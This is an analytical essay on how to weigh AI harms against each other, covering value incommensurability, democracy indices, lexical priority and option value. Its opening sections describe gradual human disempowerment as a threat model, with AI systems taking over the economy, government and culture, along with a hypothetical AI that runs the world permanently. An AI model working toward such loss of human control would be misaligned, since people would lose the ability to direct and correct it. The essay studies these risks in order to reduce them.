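*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI rebelling. Companies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has reasons to educate them and some reason not to mistreat them too badly. A company needs workers, who then have money to spend. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century.

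If AI does the work more cheaply, institutions have less reason to serve the people who used to do it. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil money, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to listen to them less. People who tried to hold on to control would lose out to competitors who didn't. Losing influence in one part of society could also weaken people's influence in others. For example, a government that handed out the profits of AI to replace lost wages would gain economic power over its citizens while needing them less.

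In the milder version of this future, the economy grows, crime falls, public services improve, and people may receive a generous income from the state. Elections still take place, but politicians rely on AI to advise them and to draft and carry out laws, and the government no longer worries about protest because it doesn't need anyone's cooperation. A metric based on deaths or dollars would show progress, as would Charles Jones's model. Kulveit and colleagues would still call it an enormous loss, even if nobody's quality of life fell, because people could no longer direct resources towards ends they had chosen. If the loss became severe and permanent, they would count it as an existential catastrophe.

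Someone who values control only as a means can reasonably reply that people want it because it protects them. Kulveit and colleagues themselves argue that disempowered people may eventually be unable to meet their basic needs, and a metric can include the resulting poverty and deaths. If one loss-of-control event in ten killed all 8 billion people, W would be 800 million, even with no value placed on control itself. In the earlier example, plan A was better once W passed about 66,667, and deaths alone take W past that point if more than 1 event in 120,000 kills everyone. So people who disagree about the value of control will often choose the same plan.

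Whether people value control for itself or only as a means matters most when losing it is safe. If an AI ran the world permanently and was certain to give everyone a long, healthy and pleasant life, nothing would have gone wrong if control is only a means. Many people would still object, as an adult might object to a guardian who makes every decision wisely and can never be dismissed. Someone who sees control as a means can answer that they object because they don't believe the guarantee, since no ruler in history has been certain to stay kind. This is plausible, and the thought experiment can't rule it out. But a person who accepts the guarantee and still objects values something that forecasts of deaths or incomes don't include.

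*Memetic Capture* (2026) gives a reason to distrust people in such a world if they say they don't mind it. Culture shapes what people want, so if AI shapes the culture, people may come to want the life they have and never feel that they have lost anything. But every generation gets its values from a culture it didn't choose, and Kulveit and colleagues note that many earlier societies would have found the modern love of individual freedom strange. To call the change a loss, someone has to judge it by today's values or show that people had no real part in making it.

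Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly, using indicators such as the share of GDP that goes to AI, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the proportion of popular content that people create. These measures could show a trend that doesn't appear in data on deaths and incomes. But they provide no way to convert a ten-point fall in human decision-making into a number of lives, and even people who value control for its own sake may be willing to give some of it up to save enough lives.

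### Democracy on a scale of its own

Democratic erosion is easier to observe than loss of control, because countries have gone through it. Hungary's score for liberal democracy roughly halved in the decade or so after 2010, on the scale published by V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg. Average incomes rose over the same period, so someone who looked only at money and deaths would have missed the change.

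V-Dem gets its scores by asking thousands of experts about particular countries. One question is whether the government tries to censor the press, with answers ranging from direct and routine censorship to almost none. Usually at least five experts answer each question for each country and year. Some experts are stricter than others, and a statistical model adjusts for this, partly by comparing their ratings of the same invented countries.

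The researchers then combine the answers into indices from 0 to 1. The index of electoral democracy has five parts: elected officials, voting rights, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. Half of the index is a weighted average of the five, and the other half is the five multiplied together. If a country scores 0.9 on each part, the average is 0.9 and the product is about 0.59, so the index is about 0.75. If freedom of expression falls to 0.5, the index falls to about 0.56. In a country that scores only 0.5 on the other four parts, the same fall in freedom of expression takes the index from about 0.33 to 0.27. The loss is about three times as large in the healthier democracy because the designers decided that the five parts support each other.

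Democracy scores depend on expert judgement, which not everyone trusts. In 2024, the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at things anyone can count, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign of the worldwide decline that expert ratings show. They suggested that the experts might have become more pessimistic. Researchers from V-Dem replied that such counts miss the subtler ways in which leaders now weaken democracy. Both could be partly right. Expert ratings of AI's effects would have the same problem, since experts read the same alarming news about AI as everyone else.

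An expert index can show that democracy is getting weaker, but not how much of the change is due to one company's model, because it describes a whole country over a whole year. The index also has no built-in conversion to deaths, so anyone comparing an attack on democracy with a flood has to supply one.

### How the Dutch compare a flood with an attack on democracy

Since the late 2000s, the Dutch government has ranked very different threats to the country in its national risk assessment. Its 2009 method guide sets out ten kinds of impact, and later editions have added more. Analysts describe a scenario in detail, then give it a letter for each kind of impact, from A (limited) to E (catastrophic), or a zero if there is none.

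On the scale from A to E, A means fewer than 10 deaths, and the thresholds rise tenfold with each letter until E, which means more than 10,000. Costs follow the same pattern, from less than €50 million for A to more than €50 billion for E. Damage to the democratic system has no natural unit, so assessors look at what the event damages, such as political representation, public administration, public order, or people's rights and freedoms, and how long the damage lasts.

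The letters then become numbers, with each letter worth three times the one before: A is 1, B is 3, C is 9, D is 27 and E is 81. Analysts multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. In the standard calculation all ten weights are equal. Here are two scenarios with invented scores:

| Kind of impact | Severe flood | AI-run election interference |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | C (9) | 0 |
| Serious injury and illness | C (9) | 0 |
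| Costs | D (27) | A (1) |
| Disruption of daily life | B (3) | 0 |
| Damage to the democratic system | 0 | D (27) |
| Public fear and anger | B (3) | C (9) |
| The other four | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all ten | 5.1 | 3.7 |

With a 10% weight on democracy, the flood scores worse than the election interference. At 20%, with the other nine kinds of impact sharing the remaining 80% equally, the flood scores about 4.5 and the election interference about 6.3. The order changes at a weight of roughly 14%. Dutch analysts rerun their rankings with different weights to see which results change. They also plot each scenario's total impact against its likelihood, so a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance don't end up with the same score.

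Scoring each kind of harm with a separate letter before combining them is better than pricing everything in dollars from the start. Anyone who disagrees with the ranking can look at the letters and apply other weights, but a reader who sees only "$6.32 billion" can't tell how distrustful people became. The scheme still contains an exchange rate, because with equal weights a D for democracy counts as much as a D for deaths. Very serious damage to the democratic system is therefore scored as equal to 1,000 to 10,000 deaths. The people who decided what each letter means for democracy set that rate, whether or not they meant to.

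The scale also stops at E, so a disaster that kills 10,001 people gets the same letter for deaths as one that kills everyone in the Netherlands. Several years of emergency rule and a permanent end to elections could likewise both get an E for democracy, although people can recover only from the first.

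## The view that some values have no common scale

Dutch analysts can rerun their rankings with more or less weight on democracy, but they can't find the right weight by experiment. Many philosophers think there is no right weight, because lives and democracy are valuable in ways that don't fit on one scale. If so, then W, the number of deaths that one loss-of-control event counts as, has no true value to discover, even with better evidence.

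The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin gave the best-known modern statement of this view, which philosophers call value pluralism, in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). Berlin thought that having more of one value, such as liberty, equality, justice, security or happiness, often means having less of another, even in an ideal world. He described human goals as "not all of them commensurable". He thought that people who grade all values on one scale treat moral decisions as calculations they could do on a slide rule.

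Berlin's evidence is ordinary experience, which shows that values conflict but not that they lack a common scale. Defences against bioweapons and cyberattacks compete for a company's money, for example, yet the company can measure both by the deaths they prevent. Chang reads Berlin as mostly using "incommensurable" for values that people can't fully achieve together, such as justice and mercy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Berlin, his account of pluralism contains many ambiguities, which have prompted other philosophers to work on the subject.

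Berlin didn't think liberty should always take priority. He wrote that a society has to weigh it against equality, security and public order, and he approved of compulsory schooling. He also warned against preserving absolute ideals at the expense of human lives. So his lecture gives little support to the view that saving lives, however many, could never justify a small loss of democracy.

### Two careers and a pay rise

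The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered something closer to a proof in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose a person could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career would be better. If the two careers were equally good, adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary would make law the better choice, just as adding a millimetre to one of two equal sticks makes it the longer stick. But an extra $1,000 doesn't seem to settle the matter, so the careers were not equally good to begin with.

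Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this the small-improvement argument. In general form it goes:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good either.

Line 1 assumes that a person can tell that neither option is better, not just that they can't see which one is. Line 2 assumes that the change is an improvement overall, so the extra $1,000 doesn't come with longer hours. Line 3 assumes that the person is still judging by the same standard, since a pay rise could easily make law a better way to build wealth without making it a better career. Line 4 also depends on the principle that whatever is better than one of two equally good things is better than the other. This is hard to deny, and it holds for length, weight and everything else that people measure with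 numbers.

The argument is a problem for a single metric because, if every option had an exact score, two options would be tied only when their scores were equal, and any improvement to either one would break the tie.

Suppose an official compares two AI model releases, one that would weaken a country's courts and one that would kill fifty people, and concludes after careful thought that neither is worse. Engineers then reduce the deaths to 49, which is a real improvement. If the official still can't call the second release better, then the damage to the courts was never equal to fifty deaths. The official could repeat the test at 49 and 48 deaths, but a single metric requires a point at which one death changes the verdict.

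One could object that one option is better, or the two are equal, and the official doesn't know which. Chang answers with cases where ignorance seems unlikely. A person who tastes coffee and tea may find neither nicer, and may find that a slightly more fragrant tea is still no nicer than the coffee. There's no hidden fact about which drink tastes better to them. A philosophy department may also compare two job candidates, read everything they have written, consult experts around the world, and conclude that neither has shown more talent. Chang thinks the department has positive evidence for this conclusion, and that anyone who calls it a mistake has to explain why careful people make it so often.

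An official comparing AI releases is in a worse position to judge than the tea drinker or the committee. Nobody has special authority over how bad it is for courts to weaken, and forecasts of AI's effects are much shakier evidence than published work. Ignorance probably explains a good part of the difficulty in real cases. But even if the official knew exactly which rulings would go wrong, for how many years, and who would die, the choice would still be hard, and it isn't clear what further fact could settle it.

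Chang has another version that doesn't rely on judgements about a particular pair. It starts with a legal career so badly paid that it is worse than a career in music, then raises the salary a dollar at a time until law is better. If one dollar can never turn the worse career into the better one, there must be a salary in between at which law is neither better nor worse. The careers can't be equally good at that salary, because then fifty cents less would make law worse and fifty cents more would make it better, so a one-dollar raise would turn the worse career into the better one.

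This resembles an old puzzle about baldness. If one hair never makes the difference between being bald and not being bald, then a bald man who gains hairs one at a time will still be bald when he has a full head of hair. That reasoning goes wrong somewhere, and the reasoning about the salaries may go wrong in the same way. Chang thinks it doesn't, but other philosophers think the comparison with baldness fully explains the salary case.

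### Incomparable, on a par, or vague

Raz concluded that careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Boot (2017) notes that Raz still thought people could make a justified choice between them. There are good reasons for each career, and it isn't unreasonable to act on either set.

Chang objects that Raz has ruled out only three relations: better, worse and equally good. She thinks there is a fourth, parity. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and they don't seem equally creative. Chang imagines a dreadful sculptor, Talentlessi, who is clearly less creative than Mozart and so comparable with him. She then imagines Talentlessi improving in tiny steps, each changing one aspect of his creativity, until he is as good as Michelangelo. She finds it implausible that any one of these steps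 could make him incomparable with Mozart if he was comparable just before. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too, and that they are on a par, since none of the usual three relations holds between them.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that this argument is a version of the baldness puzzle. "Comparable" is vague, so a chain of tiny steps that each seem harmless can lead from a clear case to a false conclusion. The objection is strong because the argument depends on each step being too small to matter.

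The moral philosopher John Broome goes further in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection *Value Incommensurability* (2022). He thinks that "better" is vague, much as "bald" is, and that incommensurability is nothing more than this vagueness. Someone could make the word precise in many ways, and each precise version would rank the two careers. If law ranks higher on some versions and music on others, it is neither true nor false that law is better.

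Broome used to rely on the principle that, roughly, if X is definitely not better than Y, and it is unclear whether Y is better than X, then Y is definitely better. Elson's counterexample is his own preference in holiday destinations. He prefers large countries to other countries and otherwise doesn't care about size. China is large, Ireland isn't, and France is a borderline case. By the principle, France is definitely a better destination than Ireland, so France must be definitely large. But the principle also implies that China is definitely better than France, so France must be definitely not large. Broome now accepts that this refutes the principle as a universal rule, though he still thinks it may hold in ordinary cases.

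His main argument now is that hard comparisons come in degrees. Some legal careers that are neither clearly better nor clearly worse than music are closer to being better than others are. Vagueness explains this easily, since a well-paid legal career is better than music on more of the precise meanings of "better" than a badly paid one is. Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, doubts that vagueness rules out incommensurability, and gives a formal model in which some comparisons are vague and others are truly incommensurable.

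For the official with two AI releases, these theories differ mainly in what they permit:

| How the two releases compare | What the official may do |
|---|---|
| One is better, or they are equal, but nobody knows which | Look for more evidence; a justified choice may be impossible until then |
| They are incomparable | Choose either, according to Raz; neither choice is justified, according to Chang |
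| They are on a par | Choose either |
| It is vague which is better | Choose either, though neither choice is clearly permissible |

On all but the first of these, no exact W is correct. Broome's theory is the most compatible with using numbers, because an analyst could treat each precise version of "worse" as one value of W and work with the whole range. Chang would object. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, she proves mathematically that assigning each thing a range of values can't represent two things that are on a par.

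### Friendship, votes and control

The small-improvement argument applies whatever the values are, whereas the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson starts from how people value things. She holds that calling something good means, roughly, that it makes sense to value it, and that there are different ways to value things, such as loving a friend, respecting a stranger or feeling awe at a painting. She adds that a comparison of two goods is true or false only if there is some point in making it. If you could save your dying mother only by giving up a friendship, you would ask what you owe your mother and your friend, rather than which is worth more overall.

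Raz gives the example of being offered a large sum to leave your spouse for a month. You would probably refuse and feel insulted, yet you might take a well-paid job that keeps you away for just as long. Raz thinks the direct trade is an insult because of what it symbolises, and that believing companionship has no price is part of being capable of companionship. In his view, people who would take the money can't have that kind of relationship, though they aren't making a mistake.

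Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, rejects both arguments. Against Anderson, she points out that a comparison can seem silly in the abstract and still have a use. Ranking a Bach concerto against a Picasso is usually pointless, but it is useful to a charity that has money for only one of them. Against Raz, she observes that you can believe a friendship is worth more than a dollar and still be a good friend. Incomparability is also symmetric, so believing that friendship and money can't be compared doesn't express any special regard for friends. Chang thinks friends actually believe that friendship is vastly better than anything money buys, which she calls "emphatic comparability".

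Voting rights fit Raz's account fairly well. Citizens who would sell their votes are treating them as property, and if everyone did this, elections would only measure who had the most money. So refusing to sell is arguably part of what makes something a vote. The difference between direct and indirect trades also applies here. A government shouldn't postpone an election in return for cheap AI services, but it may spend money on ambulances that it could have spent on polling stations. Most decisions about releasing AI models are indirect trades. The company accepts some chance of damage to elections in return for other benefits, but it isn't selling anyone's vote, so Raz's argument doesn't rule out the decision.

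Raz's argument has another weakness. It implies that a government that preferred money to elections would be making no mistake and simply wouldn't be a democracy. Anyone who wants to stop AI companies from helping such a government needs a stronger objection. Anderson's idea that votes should be treated with respect is more useful, because it gives officials a reason not to treat taking away someone's vote as just another cost in dollars. But officials with limited budgets are in the same position as the charity, so her claim that there is no point in comparing doesn't hold for them.

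Raz's argument fits human control of AI less well. A friendship exists partly because of how the friends think about it, but operators who can shut a system down control it, whatever price they would accept for giving up that ability. People also often hand control to others, such as pilots and surgeons, without losing anything they care about. The argument is more plausible for a society's control over its own future. A public willing to sell that control for a high enough income has arguably already stopped governing itself in any serious way. But losing self-government is only part of what people mean by losing control of AI.

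### Choosing without a complete ranking

People still have to choose when they can't rank some of their options. The usual advice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to the economist Amartya Sen, is to drop any option that is worse than another available option and choose among the rest. This is less demanding than choosing the best option, which may not exist.

The table adds two more invented plans to plans A and B from the earlier example. In the last two columns, one loss-of-control event counts as 10,000 deaths and as a million deaths, respectively.

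| Plan | Expected deaths a year | Yearly chance of losing control | Total if W = 10,000 | Total if W = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 10.1 | 20 |
| B | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 104 |
| C | 12 | 1 in 50,000 | 12.2 | 32 |
| D | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 13 | 1,003 |

Plan C is worse than plan A on both counts, so the company can drop it without choosing a value for W. Plan D causes the fewest deaths, but it does worse than plan B at both ends of the range. Each plan's total rises in a straight line as W rises, so D also does worse than B everywhere in between. D beats B only if W is below about 1,111, so a company that is confident W is at least 10,000 can drop D without knowing the exact figure. A and B remain, because each is better for part of the range.

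A strict pluralist might refuse to use even a range of exchange rates, arguing that it still treats losing control as some number of deaths. That pluralist can rule out C but not D, and this position seems too cautious. Compared with B, D saves one life a year but makes losing control ten times as likely, and a person can reject that trade without believing in an exact exchange rate.

The company still has to pick A or B. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, people can commit themselves to one and so create a new reason to stick with it. This makes more sense for a person choosing a career than for a company whose choice affects millions of strangers. Andersson and Herlitz suggest that when the main criteria don't settle a choice, other criteria can be considered, such as consistency with earlier choices. A company could also consider which plan would be easier to reverse, or let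 the people who would bear the risk decide.

The philosopher Caspar Hare raises a further puzzle about choice under uncertainty. Suppose that outcomes A and B are on a par, and that A+ and B+ are slightly improved versions. One gamble gives A+ if a coin lands heads and B+ if it lands tails. Another gives B for heads and A for tails. The first gamble seems better, since it offers the same chances of slightly better prizes. But however the coin lands, its prize is no better than the other gamble's, because A+ is no better than B and B+ is no better than A. Hare recommends the first gamble anyway, and philosophers disagree about whether he's right. Every AI release is a gamble of some kind, so a full theory of how to choose between releases without a common scale needs a solution to this puzzle.

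### The money pump

The best-known objection to choosing this way is that a series of reasonable choices can leave a person worse off. Broome illustrates it with a student described by Jean-Paul Sartre, who had to decide during the Second World War whether to stay in France with his mother or leave for Britain to join the Free French Forces. Suppose neither option is better. On Monday the student can leave by a fairly safe route, and he decides to stay. By Tuesday only a dangerous route remains, but leaving is still not clearly worse than staying, and this time he goes. Each choice looks reasonable by itself, but he ends up on the dangerous route when he could have taken the safe one.

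The same could happen to a company over several releases. It starts with plan B (4 expected deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing control) and switches to plan A, which isn't worse overall. Later it switches to a third plan, with 5 expected deaths and a 1 in 8,000 chance of losing control, which isn't clearly worse than A. This plan has more expected deaths and a higher chance of losing control than plan B, so if someone offered to restore plan B for a fee, the company would have good reason to pay. It could then repeat the cycle, losing money each time, which philosophers call a money pump.

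One reply is that people don't behave like this. Once he has decided to stay, the student will usually go on intending to, and Broome once argued that it's irrational to drop an intention without thinking about it. But the student may think about it and change his mind. Chang replies that by committing himself to his mother, the student makes staying more valuable, so leaving on Tuesday would be wrong. Broome answers that some people make a choice without committing to it. Rabinowicz holds that the student may prefer either option but may not have circular preferences. The usual argument for this rule is that circular preferences lead to bad results like the student's. Broome thinks this argument doesn't help, because such results are what needs explaining.

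Broome's own reply is that one of the two choices must have been wrong. In the company's case, moving from plan B to plan A is a mistake if W is below about 66,667, and moving from plan A to the new plan is a mistake if W is above about 43,478. Every possible W meets at least one of these conditions, so the company has made at least one mistake. If it is vague what W is, it may also be vague which move was the mistake. Broome's reply fits the feeling that the student has gone wrong somewhere.

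It gives the student little guidance on Tuesday, though. Broome thinks the student may still leave if he has come to regret Monday's decision. In earlier work, Broome suggested that choosing law over music also means choosing law over any worse career in music, unless you disown your first decision. Companies could turn this into a rule by recording the plans they reject and adopting nothing worse than one of them unless they are prepared to say that the rejection was a mistake. The rule stops the money pump without a common scale. It suits companies better than relying on anyone's intentions or commitments, since staff leave and boards change. The money pump therefore seems to be a good argument for keeping track of past choices but a weak one for putting an exact price on everything.

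### AI systems with the same problem

Allan McCay, who has written about AI and incommensurability since 2018, worries more about AI systems that have to make such choices themselves than about the people who regulate AI. He summarises three claims from his 2025 article *Apples and oranges*. The first is that legal work may be slower to automate than other work, because it often involves trade-offs such as justice against efficiency. The second is that an AI that handled these conflicts badly but excelled at other things would be only "super-ish", not truly superintelligent. The third is that an AI is harder to align with human values if it has to choose between outcomes that it can't compare on a shared scale. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, a 2025 paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, similarly argues that conflicting and incommensurable values make it hard for AI to model ethics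 completely, so people remain indispensable in deciding what to do.

These arguments work best if people can resolve such conflicts rationally and AI systems can't, and neither claim is obvious. If two options are on a par, there is no correct answer for the AI to miss, and a person who chooses between them has no advantage. An AI could also represent an incomplete ranking, as the table of plans does. A more convincing worry is about training. Developers who reward a system for maximising a single score build in an exact exchange rate between everything that affects the score, perhaps without noticing.

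McCay wants models that recognise when they face a choice of this kind, and proposes something like a Turing test to see how well they handle it. He later suggested an incommensurability benchmark in a 2026 post and asked readers what a good one would look like. Such a benchmark couldn't simply mark answers right or wrong, but it could check whether a model rejects options that are worse than others, identifies close cases as having no single answer, and avoids ending up back where it started when offered a series of trades.

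### Comparisons that survive

Someone who accepts this view can still rank many harms. Chang points out that very different values are easy to compare when one side is trivial and the other enormous, as with the bad painter Talentlessi and Mozart. Announcing an election result a day late harms democracy, but ten thousand deaths are clearly worse. So a company that calls democratic erosion incommensurable with deaths can't use that as a reason to refuse every comparison between them.

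On this view, no exact value of the weight W can be justified, and neither can any decision that depends on one. Pluralists and supporters of a single metric will agree about every pair of plans whose break-even value, the W at which the two plans score equally, lies outside the range people find plausible. When it lies inside that range, the metric will still rank one plan higher, but pluralists will regard that ranking as the result of somebody's choice of weight.

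A supporter of the metric can answer that a weight only has to work well enough in practice, and that any choice implies a weight anyway. Even Aristotle, who denied that money measures all value, suggested that it might do so well enough for practical purposes. As with cost-benefit analysis, this answer is reasonable only when the plausible weights are close together, and for W they aren't.

The pluralist view also gives less protection to democracy and human control than some of its supporters might hope. If weakened courts and fifty deaths are incomparable or on a par, an official may choose to save the fifty and let the courts weaken, because neither relation favours either option. Anyone who thinks the official must protect the courts, or must never accept a higher chance of losing control of AI in return for saving lives, has to argue that preventing those harms takes priority over saving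 lives.

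## The view that preventing irreversible catastrophe comes first

The best-known argument for ranking one value strictly above others is about liberty. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls proposed two principles for a just society. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, and the second limits inequalities of wealth and position. Rawls put the first ahead of the second in lexical order, so a society may not give up a basic liberty to become richer.

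### Liberty before wealth

In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, Rawls (1981) gives the basic liberties "an absolute weight" against reasons of public good. A government may not take the vote away from a group because its members would block policies the economy needs. Nor may it draft only certain groups in wartime because that is the least disruptive way to raise an army. The rule applies even when the people who lose the liberty would share the gains, so a whole population couldn't trade away its votes for prosperity.

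Rawls limited the rule to freedom of thought and conscience, the political liberties, freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the rights that come with the rule of law. He warned that a longer list would weaken the protection of the most essential liberties and bring back the balancing he wanted to avoid. One basic liberty may still give way to another, and governments may regulate how people use them. For example, a debate needs rules about who speaks when, and those rules don't violate free speech as long as people can argue for any doctrine.

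Rawls also requires the priority of liberty only under "reasonably favorable conditions", in which a society could establish the liberties and let people use them if it had the political will. Whether it could depends on its culture, experience of running institutions and wealth, though it needn't be especially rich. Rawls thought the United States met the condition. His rule allows a country too poor or chaotic to hold real elections to put economic growth first for a while. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* entry, his theory also assumes that everyone is generally willing to follow the principles. That assumption doesn't hold for companies racing to build AI, since a company that gives up a profitable product to protect liberty may lose the market to one that doesn't.

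Democratic erosion fits this rule well. If an AI product would raise incomes but help a government silence its critics, Rawls would reject it. The rule is less helpful when protecting democracy would mean more deaths. Being killed by a bioweapon isn't an economic loss, and Rawls lists the integrity of the person alongside the vote, so he gives no clear reason to rank elections above lives. Human control of AI isn't on his list, although the vote would be worth little if governments couldn't change what AI systems do. Rawls's examples are also laws that deny a liberty outright, so ranking every small cut in the chance of losing control above every other benefit goes further than he did.

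### Why a very large weight is not the same thing

A supporter of a single metric might reply that lexical priority is just a very large weight, which is true for a short list of plans. If avoiding loss of control comes first, the four plans from the previous section rank A, C, B, D, and any W above 100,000 gives the same order.

But no W makes the metric agree with the strict rule for every possible pair of plans. Suppose W is 8 billion, and a safeguard would cut the chance of losing control by 1 in a trillion but cause one death. The metric counts the safeguard's benefit as 0.008 deaths averted and rejects it, while the strict rule requires it. With a larger W, the same conflict arises at smaller probabilities. Setting W to infinity doesn't work either, because plans A and B would both score infinity and the metric couldn't rank them.

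The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that no other formula would work. Dean's lecture slides, *Utility Maximization 2*, give a short version of the proof. Assume that some formula gives better plans higher scores. For each possible chance of losing control, imagine two plans with that chance, one causing two deaths and the other causing one. Their scores differ, so there is a gap between them on the number line. If a second pair of plans is even slightly safer, both its scores must be higher than both scores in the first pair, so the two gaps don't overlap. Every gap contains at least one fraction, and no two gaps share one, so there must be at least as many fractions as possible probabilities. But the probabilities between 0 and 1 can't all be put in a numbered list, as the fractions can, so there are more probabilities than fractions and the formula can't exist.

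The proof depends on probabilities that can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. If a company rounded its estimates to the nearest 1 in a million, and no plan could kill more than 8 billion people, a W above 8 quadrillion would match the strict rule every time. Real estimates are much coarser, so in practice a company could imitate the rule with a single number. Even so, the theorem shows that the two views are different, because enough deaths always outweigh a given cut in the chance of losing control under a single metric but never under a lexical ranking. Using a lexical ranking therefore means keeping two numbers and comparing them in order.

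### Reasons to put catastrophe first

Rawls thought people need the basic liberties to work out what is just and to form and change their idea of a good life. Money can't replace these liberties, because people need them to decide what the money is for. Similarly, money can't make up for permanently losing control of AI. A country that becomes poor can still decide to do something about it, but people who had lost control of AI couldn't pursue any goal that the AI systems opposed.

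People usually make dangerous technology safer by learning from accidents, as they did with Britain's railways over many decades. But nobody could use the lessons of a catastrophe that killed everyone or ended human control to correct the mistake.

People who haven't been born can't vote on AI policy or sue a company. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, about 130 billion people would be born over the next thousand years. If extinction is the harm, counting them would raise W from 8 billion to about 138 billion. This is a reason to give extinction a larger weight, but not lexical priority.

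The argument about choices comes closest to supporting a strict priority, because it puts control in a different category from the things people use control to get. But it shows only that losing control would be terrible, not that a one-in-a-billion change in the chance of losing it matters more than a million lives. People need food to do anything else, yet they don't spend everything they have on making famine slightly less likely.

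### Three rules about catastrophe

Nick Bostrom's work on when to build superintelligence counted only people already alive, but he is better known for an argument that counts everyone who might ever live. Some utilitarians add up the well-being of all possible future people and value a 1% chance of saving a hundred lives the same as saving one life for certain. According to Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that these utilitarians should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential.

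Bostrom later turned this into a rule called maxipok: when trying to do good impartially, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb, not a lexical priority, although it mentions only the probability of catastrophe. The argument for it multiplies the reduction in risk by the number of people who could live in the future. That number could be so large that almost any cut in the risk is worth more than almost anything else, but different numbers would give different advice.

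Forethought, a research organisation, argues in *Against Maxipok* that maxipok fails even as a guide, because it depends on futures being either very good or very bad, with little in between. Suppose, with invented figures, that catastrophe has a 10% chance and is worth 0, a middling future has a 60% chance and is worth 50, and an excellent future has a 30% chance and is worth 100. The average is 60. Removing the chance of catastrophe, while leaving the odds between the other two futures unchanged, would raise it to about 66.7. Shifting 20 percentage points from the middling future to the excellent one would raise it to 70, but someone following maxipok would see no benefit in that. A world of weak democracies that could still recover is a middling future, so maxipok gives no priority to preventing the kind of decline that happened in Hungary unless it becomes permanent and drastic.

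In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979 in German, 1984 in English), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas proposed something stricter. He thought modern technology had become powerful enough to change the world in ways that past experience can't predict, so he argued that people should give bad forecasts more weight than good ones. He recommended a "heuristics of fear", in which imagining a loss shows people what they value. He also held that nobody may ever gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole" (quoted in *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Claremont Review of Books). The word "essence" extends the rule beyond extinction, and it could plausibly cover a future in which people are alive and comfortable but no longer in charge.

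Jonas's rule prohibits any risk of extinction but doesn't rank the risks. It forbids a 1 in 100,000 chance as absolutely as a 1 in 10,000 chance. If every available option carries some chance of extinction, as may now be true of AI whatever any one company does, the rule as he states it forbids them all and doesn't help anyone choose the least bad.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner took a more cautious approach in a 2006 article, borrowing a different idea from Rawls, that people should choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. As a general rule this is terrible advice, because it would rule out even crossing a road. Gardiner defends it only when three conditions hold: the people deciding lack reliable probabilities or have good reason to discount the ones they have, they care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the safe option, and the other options could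 lead to outcomes they can hardly accept. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, call the article seminal and note that more and more philosophers defend precautionary rules restricted to catastrophes.

Gardiner also counts only "realistic outcomes", so that people don't have to guard against every disaster someone can imagine. Jeroen Hopster points out that other philosophers add similar tests, such as Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement".

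Loss of control of AI meets the conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes fairly well. The condition that there is little to gain from taking the risk is harder to meet. A company choosing between a good chatbot and a slightly better one meets it, because the company can forgo the improvement. But if Bostrom is right that advanced AI could add centuries to people's lives, the condition fails and Gardiner's rule no longer applies. The rule is therefore strict only where its conditions hold.

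### What waiting is worth

Economists have an account of irreversible decisions that doesn't give anything absolute priority. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land when its future value is uncertain and it can't be restored afterwards. They showed that leaving the land alone has an extra value, now called quasi-option value, because people can learn more before they decide. According to the OECD, this value arises only when a decision combines uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn.

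Suppose a country could let an AI system run all its hospitals, and that within a year nobody would have the skills to take over again. In this example, with invented figures, the system would save 1,000 lives in the first year. After that, there is an even chance that it is sound and saves another 6,000 lives, or that it has a hidden flaw and causes 4,000 deaths.

| What the country does | Lives saved if sound | Lives saved if flawed | Average |
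|---|---|---|---|
| Never hands over | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hands over now | 7,000 | −3,000 | 2,000 |
| Waits a year, learns nothing, hands over | 6,000 | −4,000 | 1,000 |
| Waits a year, finds out, hands over only if sound | 6,000 | 0 | 3,000 |

Waiting is better than handing over now because it lets the country avoid the flawed system. An analyst who compares only "now" with "never" would miss this and recommend handing over now. The chance to learn is worth 2,000 lives, the difference between the last two rows. If the country could take the hospitals back after a year, handing over immediately would save 4,000 lives on average and there would be no reason to wait.

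This explains much of what makes irreversible harm special, using a single unit. But the extra value of waiting is limited. If the system would save more than 2,000 lives in its first year, the country should hand over at once, whereas someone who gave lexical priority to avoiding the flaw would wait no matter how many people died in the meantime.

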